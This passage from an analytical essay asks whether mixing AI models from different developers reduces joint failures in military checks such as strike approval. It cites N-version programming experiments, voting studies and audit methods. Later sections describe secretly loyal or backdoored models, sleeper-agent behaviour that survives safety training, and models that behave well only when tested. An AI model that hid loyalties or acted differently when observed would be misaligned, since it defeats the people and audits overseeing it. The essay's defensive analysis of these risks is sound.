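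The best-known example in the original study is a request for a metaphor about time, which produced two main groups of answers, about rivers and about weavers. When the re-evaluation repeated the request with 15 newer models, a river appeared in 80.5% of the answers. A weaver appeared in 13.6%, less often than a sculptor or a pickpocket. The river was dominant, but time was also one of the topics with the least varied answers among the 12 tested.

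People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so human writers might choose that metaphor nearly as often as models do. The researchers tried to collect human answers for comparison but suspected that AI had written most of the submissions, and they leave open whether the Hivemind is real.

### Convergence inside the models

Models could also make the same mistakes because capable models come to represent the world in similar ways. A model turns each sentence or image into a long list of numbers, called a representation, and things it treats as alike get similar lists. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical picture of reality, even if the models have different designs and training data, or one works with text and another with images. If so, choosing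 vendors carefully would do little to prevent shared mistakes, because all sufficiently capable models would have converged.

Researchers have also disputed how much similarity to expect by chance when testing this hypothesis. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that common measures give large models high similarity scores even when their representations are unrelated. Larger models tend to represent inputs as longer lists of numbers, which produce more chance resemblance. They also tend to have more layers. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which is higher when there are more pairs.

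To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled one model's representations so that they no longer matched the right items, then measured the similarity again. They repeated this many times and counted only similarity above the level the shuffled versions reached. The trend towards overall similarity then largely disappeared. Agreement about neighbours remained, meaning that models tend to agree on which items are most alike but not on how alike they are.

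Agreement about neighbours could still cause shared mistakes. If two models both place images of grain silos next to images of missile silos, both may mistake one for the other. This is only an inference, because Gröger and colleagues measured representations, not errors. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similar internal structure isn't enough to show that two models represent the same thing. The similarity also depends partly on which items researchers test, as *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) leaves open how to interpret strong agreement on neighbours alongside weak overall similarity.

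Even if models are converging, the cause may be something other than the reality they all describe. Earlier work also attributes convergence to shared training data, scale and similar training goals. Models that converged on an accurate picture of the world would make fewer mistakes. To keep making the same mistakes, they would have to converge on the same inaccuracies, which shared text explains better than a shared reality does.

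Stronger models tend to make more similar mistakes, which is consistent with the convergence hypothesis but could have other explanations. Faulty answer keys would produce the same tendency, as in the example with 6% of keys wrong. Ordinary progress would too, because models that have mastered the easy questions get only hard ones wrong.

### What a change of vendor could cure

These explanations matter to a buyer because they call for different remedies.

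| Why the models fail together | Would replacing one with another vendor's model help? |
|---|---|
| The case is ambiguous or lacks the information needed | No |
| They learned the same misconception from the web | Only if the new vendor filtered it out |
| One learned from the other, or they share a base model | Yes, if the new model has a separate lineage |
| They read the same false report | No, but giving them separate sources might |
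| Capable models represent the case in similar ways | Probably not, and a stronger replacement could be worse |
| The answer key is wrong | There is no failure to cure |

Switching vendors clearly addresses only one of these causes, shared lineage. That fits the finding that models from the same company make only slightly more similar mistakes than models from different companies. A buyer can address some of the other causes more easily by correcting an answer key or giving each model different documents. For open-ended requests, rewording the request also seems to help. In the re-evaluation of the Hivemind study, asking models to avoid the obvious metaphor cut the most common idea's share from 48% to about 34% of classifiable answers, though more answers became unclassifiable.

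Shared errors are equally harmful whatever their cause. Suppose one case in ten is hard, and three models each get every easy case right and a tenth of the hard cases wrong. Suppose also that their errors are independent among cases of the same difficulty. Jo's method would then find no excess correlation if it estimated the difficulties correctly. Yet all three models would err together on 1 case in 10,000, a hundred times as often as if their errors were independent across all cases.

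If those errors are wrongful approvals of a strike, people die whether the models shared a flaw or the case was hard. So a buyer estimating the risk should use the joint failure rate without adjusting for difficulty, and use the adjusted rate only to work out what might reduce joint failures.

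## How much does mixing developers reduce joint failure?

Using models from several developers prevents some joint failures, but far fewer than it would if the models were independent. The best evidence comes from programming, where researchers can run many versions of a program on the same inputs and count how often they fail together. In two such experiments, a vote among different versions gave roughly 40% of the improvement it would have given if the versions had failed independently.

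### One launch program, 27 programmers

The 27 separately written programs that failed together in the 1980s come from Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote them from the same specification for a simple anti-missile system. Each program read simulated radar points, checked them against 15 conditions, most of them geometric, and decided whether to launch an interceptor. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each so that testing wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them.

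The programs then ran on a million random cases. Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. But two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 127 expected if failures were independent, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two of those cases, eight programs failed at once.

Separating the programmers did not prevent them from making the same mistakes. In a preliminary analysis, every shared fault appeared at both universities. For example, the programs had to detect whether three points lay on a straight line, which they could do by measuring the angle at one of the points. That angle is 0° if the other two points are on the same side and 180° if they are on opposite sides. More than one programmer forgot the 180° case. Knight and Leveson blamed a poor grasp of geometry, and thought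 that no shared fault came from an ambiguity in the specification.

Majority voting still prevented about 95% of failures. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, calculated from the same data that an average program failed on 698 cases per million, while an average trio deciding by majority failed on 37. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, an average trio would have failed on about one, so the actual rate was more than 30 times the rate expected under independence.

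### The same program from coding agents

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI. It used 23 models, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba, inside five coding agents (tools that let a model write and run code). Each model wrote the launch program in three programming languages, making 69 configurations. Of these, 48 produced a version that passed the 200 tests. Most of the others produced no working program.

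On a million new cases, 27 of the 48 versions never failed. Two or more versions failed together on 429 cases, compared with 115 expected if they had failed independently. A single mistake accounts for nearly all of these joint failures. The published counts imply that 18 of the 48 versions failed on the same 419 cases.

The mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which two of the conditions depend on. This check requires the smallest circle that contains the points, but many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) are nearly in a line. They fit inside a circle of radius 5, but the circle that passes through all three has a radius of 13. A program with this fault would wrongly conclude that they don't fit inside a circle of radius 6.

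Versions in all three languages and from several coding agents had the fault. Changing the agent made only a modest difference. When both versions in a pair failed at least once, they failed on exactly the same cases in 65% of same-agent pairs and 55% of different-agent pairs.

Ron and colleagues then formed all 17,296 possible trios of versions and had each trio decide by majority vote. The mean number of failures fell from 387 for a single version to 131 for a trio, and 11,844 trios never failed. They conclude that combining versions from coding agents is a useful engineering strategy.

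The fall in the mean number of failures exaggerates the benefit of voting, because one very poor version failed on 10,469 cases and the other two members of a trio would outvote it on most of them. Discarding that version would cut the mean for single versions to about 173 without any voting. The share that never failed is a fairer measure: 56% of single versions, compared with 68% of trios.

Voting was weakest against the shared mistake, the circle fault. A version picked at random had a 38% chance of having the fault, and a trio had a 31% chance of containing at least two versions with it, which is enough to lose the vote. A rule that fails only when every member fails would have protected much better, because the chance that all three had the fault was under 5%. The experiment counted an error in any of 241 outputs as a failure, and the launch decision was only one of them, so these figures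 aren't rates of wrongful launches.

Choosing all three versions from one developer, OpenAI, would have been safest. None of the 11 versions from its Codex agent ever failed, so no trio of them would have failed either. A buyer couldn't have known this from the 200 tests, because all 48 versions had passed them.

### What changing vendors can't fix

Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, but their analysis supports a narrower claim, because they found real ambiguity in only two of the 15 conditions, both about angles. The circle fault is a mistake about geometry, not a different reading of unclear instructions.

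A program could measure such an angle from either side. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the specification required programs to treat nearly equal numbers as equal, so the methods gave different answers in borderline cases. Versions written by Gemini 3.1 Pro used one method and the reference program used the other. Since the circle fault accounts for 419 of the 429 joint failures, this ambiguity can have caused at most the other ten.

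Ambiguity would probably matter more in practice, because this specification was unusually clear. Knight and Leveson had rewritten it after an earlier experiment exposed its ambiguities. Military instructions seldom get such revision. If three models are ordered to refuse any strike that would cause "excessive" civilian harm, and the order doesn't define "excessive", each model has to infer what it means. Replacing one model with another company's leaves the order just as vague. Ghanem points out that a panel of any size judges the work against a specification it did not write and cannot question.

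If an instruction is unclear, different models may at least guess differently at its meaning, and their disagreement would alert the people in charge to the problem. Copies of one model would be more likely to agree on a single reading.

### Why a second study sounds less hopeful

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested many more tasks. Twelve models wrote solutions to 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt. The researchers discarded any solution that failed three basic tests, a screen similar to the one in the launch experiments. They then counted a solution or group as correct on a problem only if it passed all the remaining tests.

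Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one solution to 0.90 for a majority vote of three and 0.91 for a vote of five. To judge whether that is a lot, Nogueira and colleagues compared it with what independence would have given:

share of the independent gain = actual gain from voting ÷ gain expected if failures were independent

The gain in reliability was 0.43 times what independent failures would have produced for three solutions, and 0.44 times for five. Reliability rose by 0.03, from 0.88 to 0.91, so independent failures would have raised it by about 0.07, to roughly 0.95.

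When all the solutions came from one model, the share was only 0.27 for three solutions and 0.24 for five. Using more than one programming language raised the share from 0.37 to 0.44, while using more than one style of prompt hardly changed it. All twelve models gained more from being grouped with other models than with more of their own attempts. But the researchers counted two OpenAI models as different, so the result shows the value of mixing models rather than developers.

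The two papers reach different conclusions mainly because they make different comparisons. Ron and colleagues test whether a trio does better than an average single version, and it clearly does. Nogueira and colleagues examine how close a group comes to independence and whether it beats the best single model. Applying their formula to the failure counts from the launch program gives a similar result.

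| | Launch program | Contest problems |
|---|---|---|
| Single versions that passed every test | 56% | 88% |
| Trios that passed every test | 68% | 90% |
| Share of the independent gain | about 0.37 | 0.43 |
| Best single version or model | no failures | 98% |

So the results largely agree, even though the launch experiment used stronger models, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, while most of the models that solved the contest problems were small or old. Neither baseline accounts for difficulty, so no choice of models could make up the whole shortfall.

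Nogueira and colleagues also inspected about 650 faulty solutions by hand. On one problem, 34 solutions failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same fault: they inferred how values on a grid were connected from totals such as the grid's size, without using the layout. Judging by failed tests alone would have made these solutions seem more independent than they were.

The stronger models had more distinctive failures here, contrary to the usual trend of more accurate models making more similar mistakes. The weaker models shared simple faults that the strongest avoided, such as using a method too slow for large inputs. The pair with the least overlap, OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 0.59 of the independent gain in groups of three.

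### Voting against the best single model

No combination in that study was more reliable than the best single model. GPT-OSS alone had a reliability of 0.98, and the most reliable pairing, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1-mini, had 0.97.

On exam questions, too, a majority vote often fails to beat the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5%. In *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026), Donghwan Kim formed every possible trio from 30 models, and the vote beat the trio's best member in only 10% of cases.

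That comparison is a little unfair to voting because it uses the results to identify the best member, while a buyer has to choose in advance. When Kim used half the questions to pick the best member and the other half to compare it with the vote, the vote won in 19% of trios and lost or drew in the rest.

These results are weaker evidence about schemes in which every model must approve. The best model got 9.5% of the Colombian questions wrong, but all 15 models were wrong at once on only 1.6%. Majority voting lost that advantage because several wrong models could outvote a right one.

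### Choosing models for difference

A buyer could try to do better than a random mixture by choosing models whose errors overlap least. The minimum error rate that Turkmen and colleagues derived for equally accurate, equally correlated models shows how much this could achieve:

lowest possible error rate = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) ÷ √ρ)

Here α is each model's accuracy, ρ is the correlation between the models' hidden scores, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, the function that turns a number into a probability.

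On medical questions, ρ was about 0.7 to 0.8 for models of the same family and 0.4 to 0.5 for models of different families. If each model is 90% accurate, the formula gives a minimum error rate, however many models are added, of 6.9% when ρ is 0.75 and 2.8% when it is 0.45. Mixing families would therefore cut the minimum by more than half. On general exam questions, ρ was about 0.8 within families and 0.65 across them, so mixing would lower the minimum only from 7.6% to 5.6%.

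The selection method starts with the most accurate model, then at each step adds the model whose answers give the most information about the right answer, given the answers already collected. It can therefore choose a slightly less accurate model that errs on different questions over a more accurate one that adds no new information.

On the medical questions, the method chose two OpenAI models, then Alibaba's Qwen3, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. That group was wrong 16.3% of the time. Groups of five chosen by accuracy alone were mostly OpenAI models and were wrong 17.0% of the time, so the improvement was small. GPT-5-chat, the best single model, was wrong about 16.9% of the time on its own in one of the runs, so adding four models chosen by the method removed roughly one error in 30.

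A rival method that penalised any similarity between answers did worse. It soon selected two of the weakest models, each about 66% accurate, and its error rate levelled off at around 17.3%.

The method also needs a large set of questions with known answers. Turkmen and colleagues used 80% of their questions to learn how the models' errors overlapped and the other 20% to test the result. A defence ministry would have few comparable cases in which everyone agrees whether a strike was right.

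Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, look for difference without an answer key. They collected 50 answers from each of 38 models to 100 open-ended requests and measured how well a file-compression program could compress the answers together. Compression works by storing repeated patterns only once, so two texts with similar patterns take up little more space together than one does alone:

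compression distance = (size of both together − size of the smaller) ÷ size of the larger

If two answers compress to 100 and 120 bytes separately and 150 together, the distance between them is (150 − 100) ÷ 120, or about 0.42. Part of this distance reflects only which characters each model uses most. To remove that part, Tieman and Markou scrambled the order of the characters in every answer, measured the distances again and kept only the differences that the scrambled distances didn't account for.

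They then gave the same models ten unrelated sets of test questions and scored how often each pair gave the same wrong answer, with 0 meaning no more often than chance. The score was 0.167 for pairs with the smallest compression distances and 0.086, or 48% lower, for those with the largest. It was nearly the same for pairs whose answers were closest in meaning (0.141) and those whose answers were furthest apart (0.139).

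A buyer could use this test on closed models such as Claude and GPT because it needs only their ordinary answers, but it would be a rough guide to any particular pair. After allowing for accuracy and meaning, the correlation between distance and shared error was only −0.22, although it was negative on all ten sets of questions. Without the adjustment for character use, greater distance went with slightly more shared error. Even the most different pairs agreed on wrong answers more often than chance. Tieman and Markou have not tested whether choosing distant models makes a group more reliable.

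### The case for mixing developers

Models can be useful checks on one another without being fully independent. The programs in the 1986 launch trios were far from independent, but the trios failed 19 times less often than single programs. A buyer who rejected mixing developers because their models aren't fully independent would give up a large benefit.

A second developer's model may also find errors that the first one misses. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two separate reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may simply be the better reviewer. The records of Claude's reviews were also incomplete. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model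 from another developer, was no better than Claude at reviewing Claude's work.

*Verification Mirage* (2026) has cleaner evidence that models are poor judges of their own mistakes. It had models check answers to questions about medical images. Every model was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than those of another model. This held after adjusting for how lenient each checker was and how convincing each model's wrong answers were.

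The benefit of mixing developers may shrink as models improve. Littlewood and colleagues also examined a later NASA experiment with 20 programs, run under six sets of conditions. Trios failed 64 times less often than single programs when single programs failed on 6,387 cases per million, but only half as often when single programs failed on 38 per million. The 1986 data mostly showed the opposite pattern once the worst programs were removed, so it is hard to predict whether the benefit will shrink or grow as frontier models improve.

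For the same reason, a buyer shouldn't calculate the benefit in advance by multiplying error rates. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson explain that they objected to relying on several versions for extremely high reliability without evidence, and that they never said people should stop using the method. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can supply that evidence at the very low failure rates that life-critical software requires.

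Mixing developers helps most against a corrupt insider, a threat that none of these experiments measured. Suppose there is a 1 in 50 chance that someone has secretly made a given developer's model loyal to them. If all three models that must approve an order come from that developer, there is a 1 in 50 chance that all three will obey that person. If they come from three different developers, that person has to subvert the models at all three.

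Those three events wouldn't be fully independent, since someone able to subvert one company might well have the money or official power to subvert another. Suppose that subverting the first company raises the chance of subverting the second to 1 in 10, and that subverting both raises the chance of subverting the third to 1 in 2. The chance of controlling all three is then 1/50 × 1/10 × 1/2, or 1 in 1,000. That is 125 times the chance under full independence (1 in 125,000), but one-twentieth of the 1 in 50 chance when relying on one developer.

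When every model must approve an order, each added developer is also another company whose insiders could block a legitimate one. If each of three developers has a 1 in 50 chance of supplying a disloyal model, the chance that at least one model is disloyal could be almost 6%, compared with 2% for a single developer. A majority rule would stop one disloyal model from blocking orders, but an insider would then need to subvert only two developers, instead of three, to get an improper order approved.

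## Could an audit certify models as independent for security use?

An audit could show that particular versions of some models rarely fail together on one kind of task, but that falls well short of showing that the models are independent. Such a result also gives little protection against an attacker who can choose the cases or who planted a backdoor before the audit.

### What a certificate would have to say

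Nobody could test a certificate stating only that three models are independent, because the correlation between two models' errors can vary widely by task. For Claude and Gemini, it ranged from 0.12 to 0.96. A useful certificate would have to be specific, as in this invented example for three models that must all approve a strike.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Models | Three named versions, each identified by a hash of its weights |
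| Setup | The instructions, documents and software that each model gets |
| Task | Refusing strikes on protected sites, judged from satellite images and written reports |
| Joint failure rate | With 95% confidence, all three wrongly approve fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the strikes they should refuse |
| Origin | No shared base model, no distillation between the three, and a stated limit on shared training data |
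| Threats covered | Ordinary mistakes, and a corrupt insider at one developer |
| Threats not covered | Poisoned web text, and attackers who can test their inputs on the same models |
| Expiry | After 90 days, or when anyone changes a model or its setup |

A hash is a short code calculated from a file. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so a buyer can compare hashes to confirm that the model in use is the one the auditor tested. This is easy if the military runs the models on its own machines. If the developers run them, the buyer has to either find another way to check or trust the developers.

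The failure rate has to cover all three models at once, because certifying each pair wouldn't certify the three together. Ghanem also recommends a separate figure for each type of fault, because a checker can be independent of a model on one type and closely tied to it on another. Ghanem treats the choice of an acceptable rate as a policy decision for a named person who is accountable for the system.

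An audit would need different kinds of evidence for the different threats listed. Test results can support the claim about ordinary mistakes, but the claim about a corrupt insider depends on who had access to each company's training, which auditors could not learn from any set of test questions.

### Separate organisations as a precedent

Software engineers have long required independent review of critical programs. Under the IEEE 1012 standard, technical independence means the reviewers didn't help build the system and form their own view of the problem. Managerial independence means they choose what to examine and can report faults without the developer's permission. Financial independence means the developer doesn't control their budget.

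The National Academies, which advise the US government, describe such independence as freedom to work without interference or restraint. They warn that tight deadlines and budgets can push managers to cut the review, even though large changes and critical deadlines are reasons to expand it. An auditor of AI models would face the same pressure if the developers paid for the audit, so the managerial and financial conditions would still be useful.

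However, the conditions are a poor guide to whether two models fail independently. Ghanem argues that standards use separate organisations as a proxy for separate failures, and that this stops working once both organisations use related models. Unlike the people in two separate teams, the models that two companies run can easily be copies of each other.

Ghanem predicts that measured overlap in data, lineage and training will be a better guide than vendors' names to which models fail together. The prediction would be wrong if names alone explained most of the differences in joint failure between pairs of models. The evidence so far supports the doubt about names. In Kim and colleagues' study, having the same developer added only a few percentage points to models' agreement on wrong answers. People outside the companies can't test the rest of the prediction on frontier models without knowing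 how much data the models share.

Ghanem lists six things that two AI systems can share and suggests tests for each. Several of the tests use the coincident-failure ratio, which compares two systems' rate of joint failure with the rate expected if they failed independently.

| What they share | What can go wrong | Suggested tests |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Both learn the same idea of what is normal, or the same poisoned text | Disclosure of the overlap; harmless marker texts planted in public sources |
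| Lineage | Their errors are nearly identical | Coincident-failure ratio; agreement on mistakes |
| Training procedure and vendor | They favour answers like their own and refuse the same things | Ratio across vendors; judging with the writer's identity hidden |
| Tools and context | One malicious document or bad setting affects both | Review of the settings; harmless planted instructions |
| Method of checking | Two learned systems have the same learned blind spots | Ratio for each type of fault; a list of the faults that fixed rules can catch |
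| What they check against | A mistake in the written instructions gets past both | Review by whoever owns the requirement; planted cases where the instructions are wrong |

Buyers can do part of such an audit without the developers' help. They control the instructions and documents the models get, and they can count how many of their own cases both models fail. Measuring shared training data requires disclosure from both developers.

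### What nuclear regulators ask for

Nuclear regulators have worried about joint failure since at least 1969, when the US Atomic Energy Commission asked reactor manufacturers to examine their designs for it. Its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), calls this common-cause failure, in which several systems, usually identical, fail for a shared reason. *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) describes how NRC staff should judge whether a plant's digital controls are protected against it.

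A plant can rule out a common-cause failure by using parts that work differently. Those parts must not share power supplies, memory or communications whose failure would stop the plant from performing a safety function. They also must not share engineering or maintenance tools whose failure could affect them all. Two AI developers that used the same filter to choose web pages, or the same rival model to grade answers, would arguably break an equivalent rule for AI models, even if they had no other connection.

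A plant can also rule out a common-cause failure by testing alone, but only if the system is simple enough to test completely. The tests have to cover every possible combination and sequence of inputs and every path through the program. No language model could meet that standard, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ possible messages of 100 tokens.

The NRC is also wary of scores. One of its technical reports describes a way to calculate a system's diversity, but the guidance warns that the method "has not been benchmarked" and shouldn't be the only argument for a design. The effective number of models deserves similar caution as a pass mark for security.

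Traditional design analysis can't predict how likely joint failures are, so the NRC usually has applicants assume that one happens and work out what the plant would do, instead of asking for a certified failure rate. The applicant then has to show that something else would prevent or limit the harm, or that the risk is insignificant. The control room also needs displays and manual controls that are unlikely to fail for the same reason, unless the plant has an equally safe alternative.

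With the three models, this approach would start by assuming that all of them wrongly approve a strike. The joint failure may do no harm if a person still has to release the weapon and has time to check the target. But if the weapon fires automatically, no safeguard is left to limit the harm, however low the failure rate was in testing.

The NRC requires more evidence for more important equipment. A system that shuts down the reactor gets closer scrutiny than one that cools the control room, but if the two were connected, both would get the stricter review. Similarly, a model that only drafts reports could need a stricter audit once its reports are used in targeting decisions.

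These rules are still changing. NRC's *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018* (2025) proposes a legal requirement that safety systems address common-cause failures, but leaves the methods to guidance and individual review. The NRC has also endorsed the 2004 edition of IEEE 1012, with some exceptions, for reviewing reactor safety software. The NRC therefore asks for both independent reviewers and protection against common-cause failure, and doesn't accept one as proof of the other.

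### Auditing the records

An auditor trying to establish where two models came from would start with the developers' records. A training log can show which data a model learned from and in what order. Developers also save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training so they can resume training after a crash. The makers of the open Pythia and OLMo models publish much of this material, but the leading commercial developers don't.

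An auditor with both companies' logs could look for a rival's model among the sources of training data and compare the two sets of training documents. But records can be wrong even when nobody is cheating, as EleutherAI's almost certainly were for one Pythia model. Even an accurate log may show that a developer collected a web page without showing that a rival's model wrote it.

An AI bill of materials would be simpler to inspect. A software bill of materials lists a program's components, and two common formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now have fields for AI models and datasets. Developers could already use them to list a model's base, its main datasets and the outside models that wrote some of its training data. A complete list for Composer 2 would have included Kimi K2.5. But the developer fills in the list, and neither format can be used to prove that the list is complete.

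Cryptographic proofs of training are meant to let auditors check such claims, but they are still experimental. In proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, the developer gives the auditor a series of checkpoints and the data used between them. The auditor repeats the training between some of the checkpoints and checks that each result is close to the next checkpoint. Different chips produce slightly different results, so the auditor has to accept near matches. Other researchers have since found ways to forge proofs that pass.

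An audit that checks only a sample of training can also miss tampering. If a dishonest employee adds 250 poisoned documents during one of 1,000 training intervals and leaves them out of the log, an auditor who repeats 20 intervals at random has a 2% chance of picking the poisoned interval. Repeating all 1,000 would take about as much compute as training the model again.

A zero-knowledge proof could let a developer prove that it followed a stated procedure without revealing its data or weights. In 2024, a system called Kaizen took about 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image model with 10 million weights. Kimi K2 has about 100,000 times as many weights, and training a model takes a great many steps. Even a perfect proof would show only that the weights came from the listed data, which could include unnoticed poisoned pages.

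Secrecy is the more immediate obstacle. Developers worry about copyright lawsuits and rivals, and some of their data is users' private conversations. Disclosure laws require only summaries. A military customer could demand more in its contracts without making the companies publish anything. An auditor could compare fingerprints of both companies' documents on a secure machine and report only the overlap.

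### Auditing by testing

An auditor can also run the models together and count joint failures. Suppose three models each judge n strikes that they should refuse, and they never all approve the same one. If the true joint failure rate is p, and the cases are separate random draws, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%:

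upper bound on the joint failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 is a rounded value of −ln 0.05. With one joint failure in the test, the bound rises to about 4.7 ÷ n.

| Rate to certify | Cases needed with no joint failures | Cases needed with one joint failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.7 million |

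Chen calls a similar calculation a certificate, but uses the lowest plausible all-wrong rate to find the most that combining models could gain. A security certificate needs the highest plausible rate. For the mathematics problems that all 67 models were tested on, that rate was 8.1%, which is far too high for uses where a failure would be dangerous.

Running the models is cheap. Chen's main set of tests on the 67 models cost about $111. Finding cases with known right answers takes much more work. If experts needed ten minutes to settle each case, 3 million cases would take 500,000 hours, or 250 years of full-time work for one person.

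Rewording the same cases to make a test larger may add little evidence about how often models fail together. For their study of nuclear crises, Jensen and colleagues turned 151 scenarios into 9,514 prompts. Suppose an auditor did the same with cases that had right answers and found no joint failures. If the prompts counted as 9,514 separate cases, they would support an upper bound of about 1 in 3,000 on the joint failure rate. But if joint failures depend on the scenario rather than the wording, there are only 151 separate cases, and the bound is about 1 in 50.

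Using AI to write the cases would be cheaper still, but a model that lacks knowledge of some type of mistake is unlikely to write a test for it, and audited models with the same gap will pass. Automated marking can also distort the results. An early version of Chen's marking program misread long answers, and correcting it changed one model's measured accuracy by 26 percentage points. An error like that could easily hide a few joint failures or create false ones.

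The test cases also have to resemble real ones. Ghanem describes a model built to find security flaws in code. It scored 68% on a popular benchmark, but only about 3% after researchers removed duplicated and mislabelled samples. A clean result on old, clear satellite images could be just as misleading about new ones taken through smoke.

Repeating an audit also raises the chance of passing by luck. A trio whose joint failure rate is exactly 1 in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing a test of 3,000 fresh cases. If the developers can try ten times and show the buyer only the best result, the chance of passing at least once rises to 40%. The certificate would have to list every attempt, including those with other auditors.

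### When an attacker chooses the cases

All these figures assume that real cases are distributed much like the test cases, but an attacker will search for cases that the models wrongly approve. Suppose all three models in a system wrongly approve the same 1 case in 1,000, and the attacker has private access to those models. After 3,000 random tries, the attacker has a 95% chance of finding a case that all three wrongly approve. The attacker can then submit that case to the real system, where the chance of wrongful approval is close to 100%.

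At a rate of one in a million, an attacker searching at random would need about 3 million tries. That may be feasible, since Anthropic says Alibaba sent Claude nearly that many requests in a single day. Attackers can also start with a case that nearly works and keep changing it. In research that Ghanem cites, renaming parts of a program changed GPT-4's verdict on its security in about one case in six, and adding unrelated library functions changed it in about one in four. Attacks developed on one model often work on others.

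A backdoor is even harder to find by testing. If its trigger is a sequence of five words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences, so three million random tests would almost certainly miss it. The person who planted the backdoor knows the trigger and needs only one try to activate it.

An auditor could instead hire skilled attackers and certify how much effort they spent without success. Safes are already rated this way. A TL-30 rating means a safe resisted experts with ordinary tools for 30 minutes of working time. A certificate for AI models could state that ten experts with full access spent a month looking for a joint failure and found none. This would be better evidence of resistance to attackers than 3,000 random cases, but it wouldn't give a failure rate, and someone with more time or a better method might still succeed.

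### When a model changes or recognises a test

An update can change which cases a model gets wrong, so the old joint failure rate becomes unreliable for every group that includes the model. Ghanem recommends measuring again whenever either side changes its model, vendor or fine-tuning. If three developers each released an update every month, a trio with one model from each would need 36 audits a year, or 108,000 new cases at 3,000 per audit.

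Reusing old test cases would save money, but Ghanem warns that someone who learns the cases can tune a system to pass them, and recommends keeping the cases secret and replacing them regularly. The buyer could also freeze all three models until the certificate expires, but then they wouldn't get fixes for newly discovered weaknesses, and attackers would have longer to study them.

A model might also behave well only when it is being tested, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did for years. Their software detected laboratory emissions tests and cut pollution during them, but on the road some cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Regulators could learn almost nothing about normal driving from the laboratory measurements, even though the measurements were accurate.

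A secretly loyal model that could tell a test from a real order would pass any number of trials. Further training might not remove the loyalty. Ghanem cites an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues in which a model trained to insert security flaws under a trigger condition kept doing so after safety training. Auditors can make tests harder to recognize by hiding them in ordinary work, with the weapons disconnected. This could catch a model that misbehaves whenever it doesn't detect a test, but not one that misbehaves only in response to a trigger the auditor doesn't know.

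### Whether an audit can only disqualify

A sceptic might say that an audit can disqualify a pair of models but never certify a pair as independent. Ancestry tests seem to have this limit. The test by Zhu and colleagues does not account for distillation, and Zhang and colleagues assume that nobody is trying to evade theirs. Likewise, a few joint failures can prove that two models fail together too often, but no number of clean trials can rule this out completely.

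No audit could certify that two models are completely independent. Complete independence would also be the wrong standard, because every pair of frontier models would probably fail it.

An auditor who rejects a pair of models has to specify the threat they were rejected for. If two models share a base, the auditor has good reason to reject them as checks on a backdoor in that base, but the same pair could still be useful against an insider who altered only one of them during fine-tuning.

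An audit could certify three models for one task and a limited time, with a joint failure rate no higher than a stated limit. Regulators rarely certify anything without conditions. They can't prove that a medicine has no rare side effects, so they approve it for a named illness after trials of a certain size, and can withdraw approval if patients are harmed. A conditional claim about three models would be narrow enough to test, and a buyer could compare it with the same claim about another three.

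Certificates could also be graded. IEEE 1012 (IEEE, 2025) already sets different requirements for systems of different integrity levels. For models that check each other's translations, a few hundred clean cases and a declared list of base models might be enough. Models that can disconnect a military network might need thousands of secret cases and a comparison of their weights. For models that help approve strikes, an auditor could add a month of expert attacks and require frozen versions, and still refuse to let the models make the final decision.

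This reply works well for ordinary mistakes. It is weaker for security, because the figures depend on cases in use being much like those in the test, and a hostile government will try to make sure they aren't. Officials may also forget the conditions attached to a certificate. They could treat a certificate for spotting hospitals in satellite images as general proof that three models are independent, and later cite it to justify using those models to judge whether an order is lawful.

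### Building checks that differ more

A buyer who can't get enough assurance from an audit can use a different checker, such as a model built for the purpose with its own base weights, data and staff. This model wouldn't have to be a general assistant. One that only looks for hospitals in satellite images could learn from images alone, so it wouldn't be exposed to misconceptions or poisoned data in web text.

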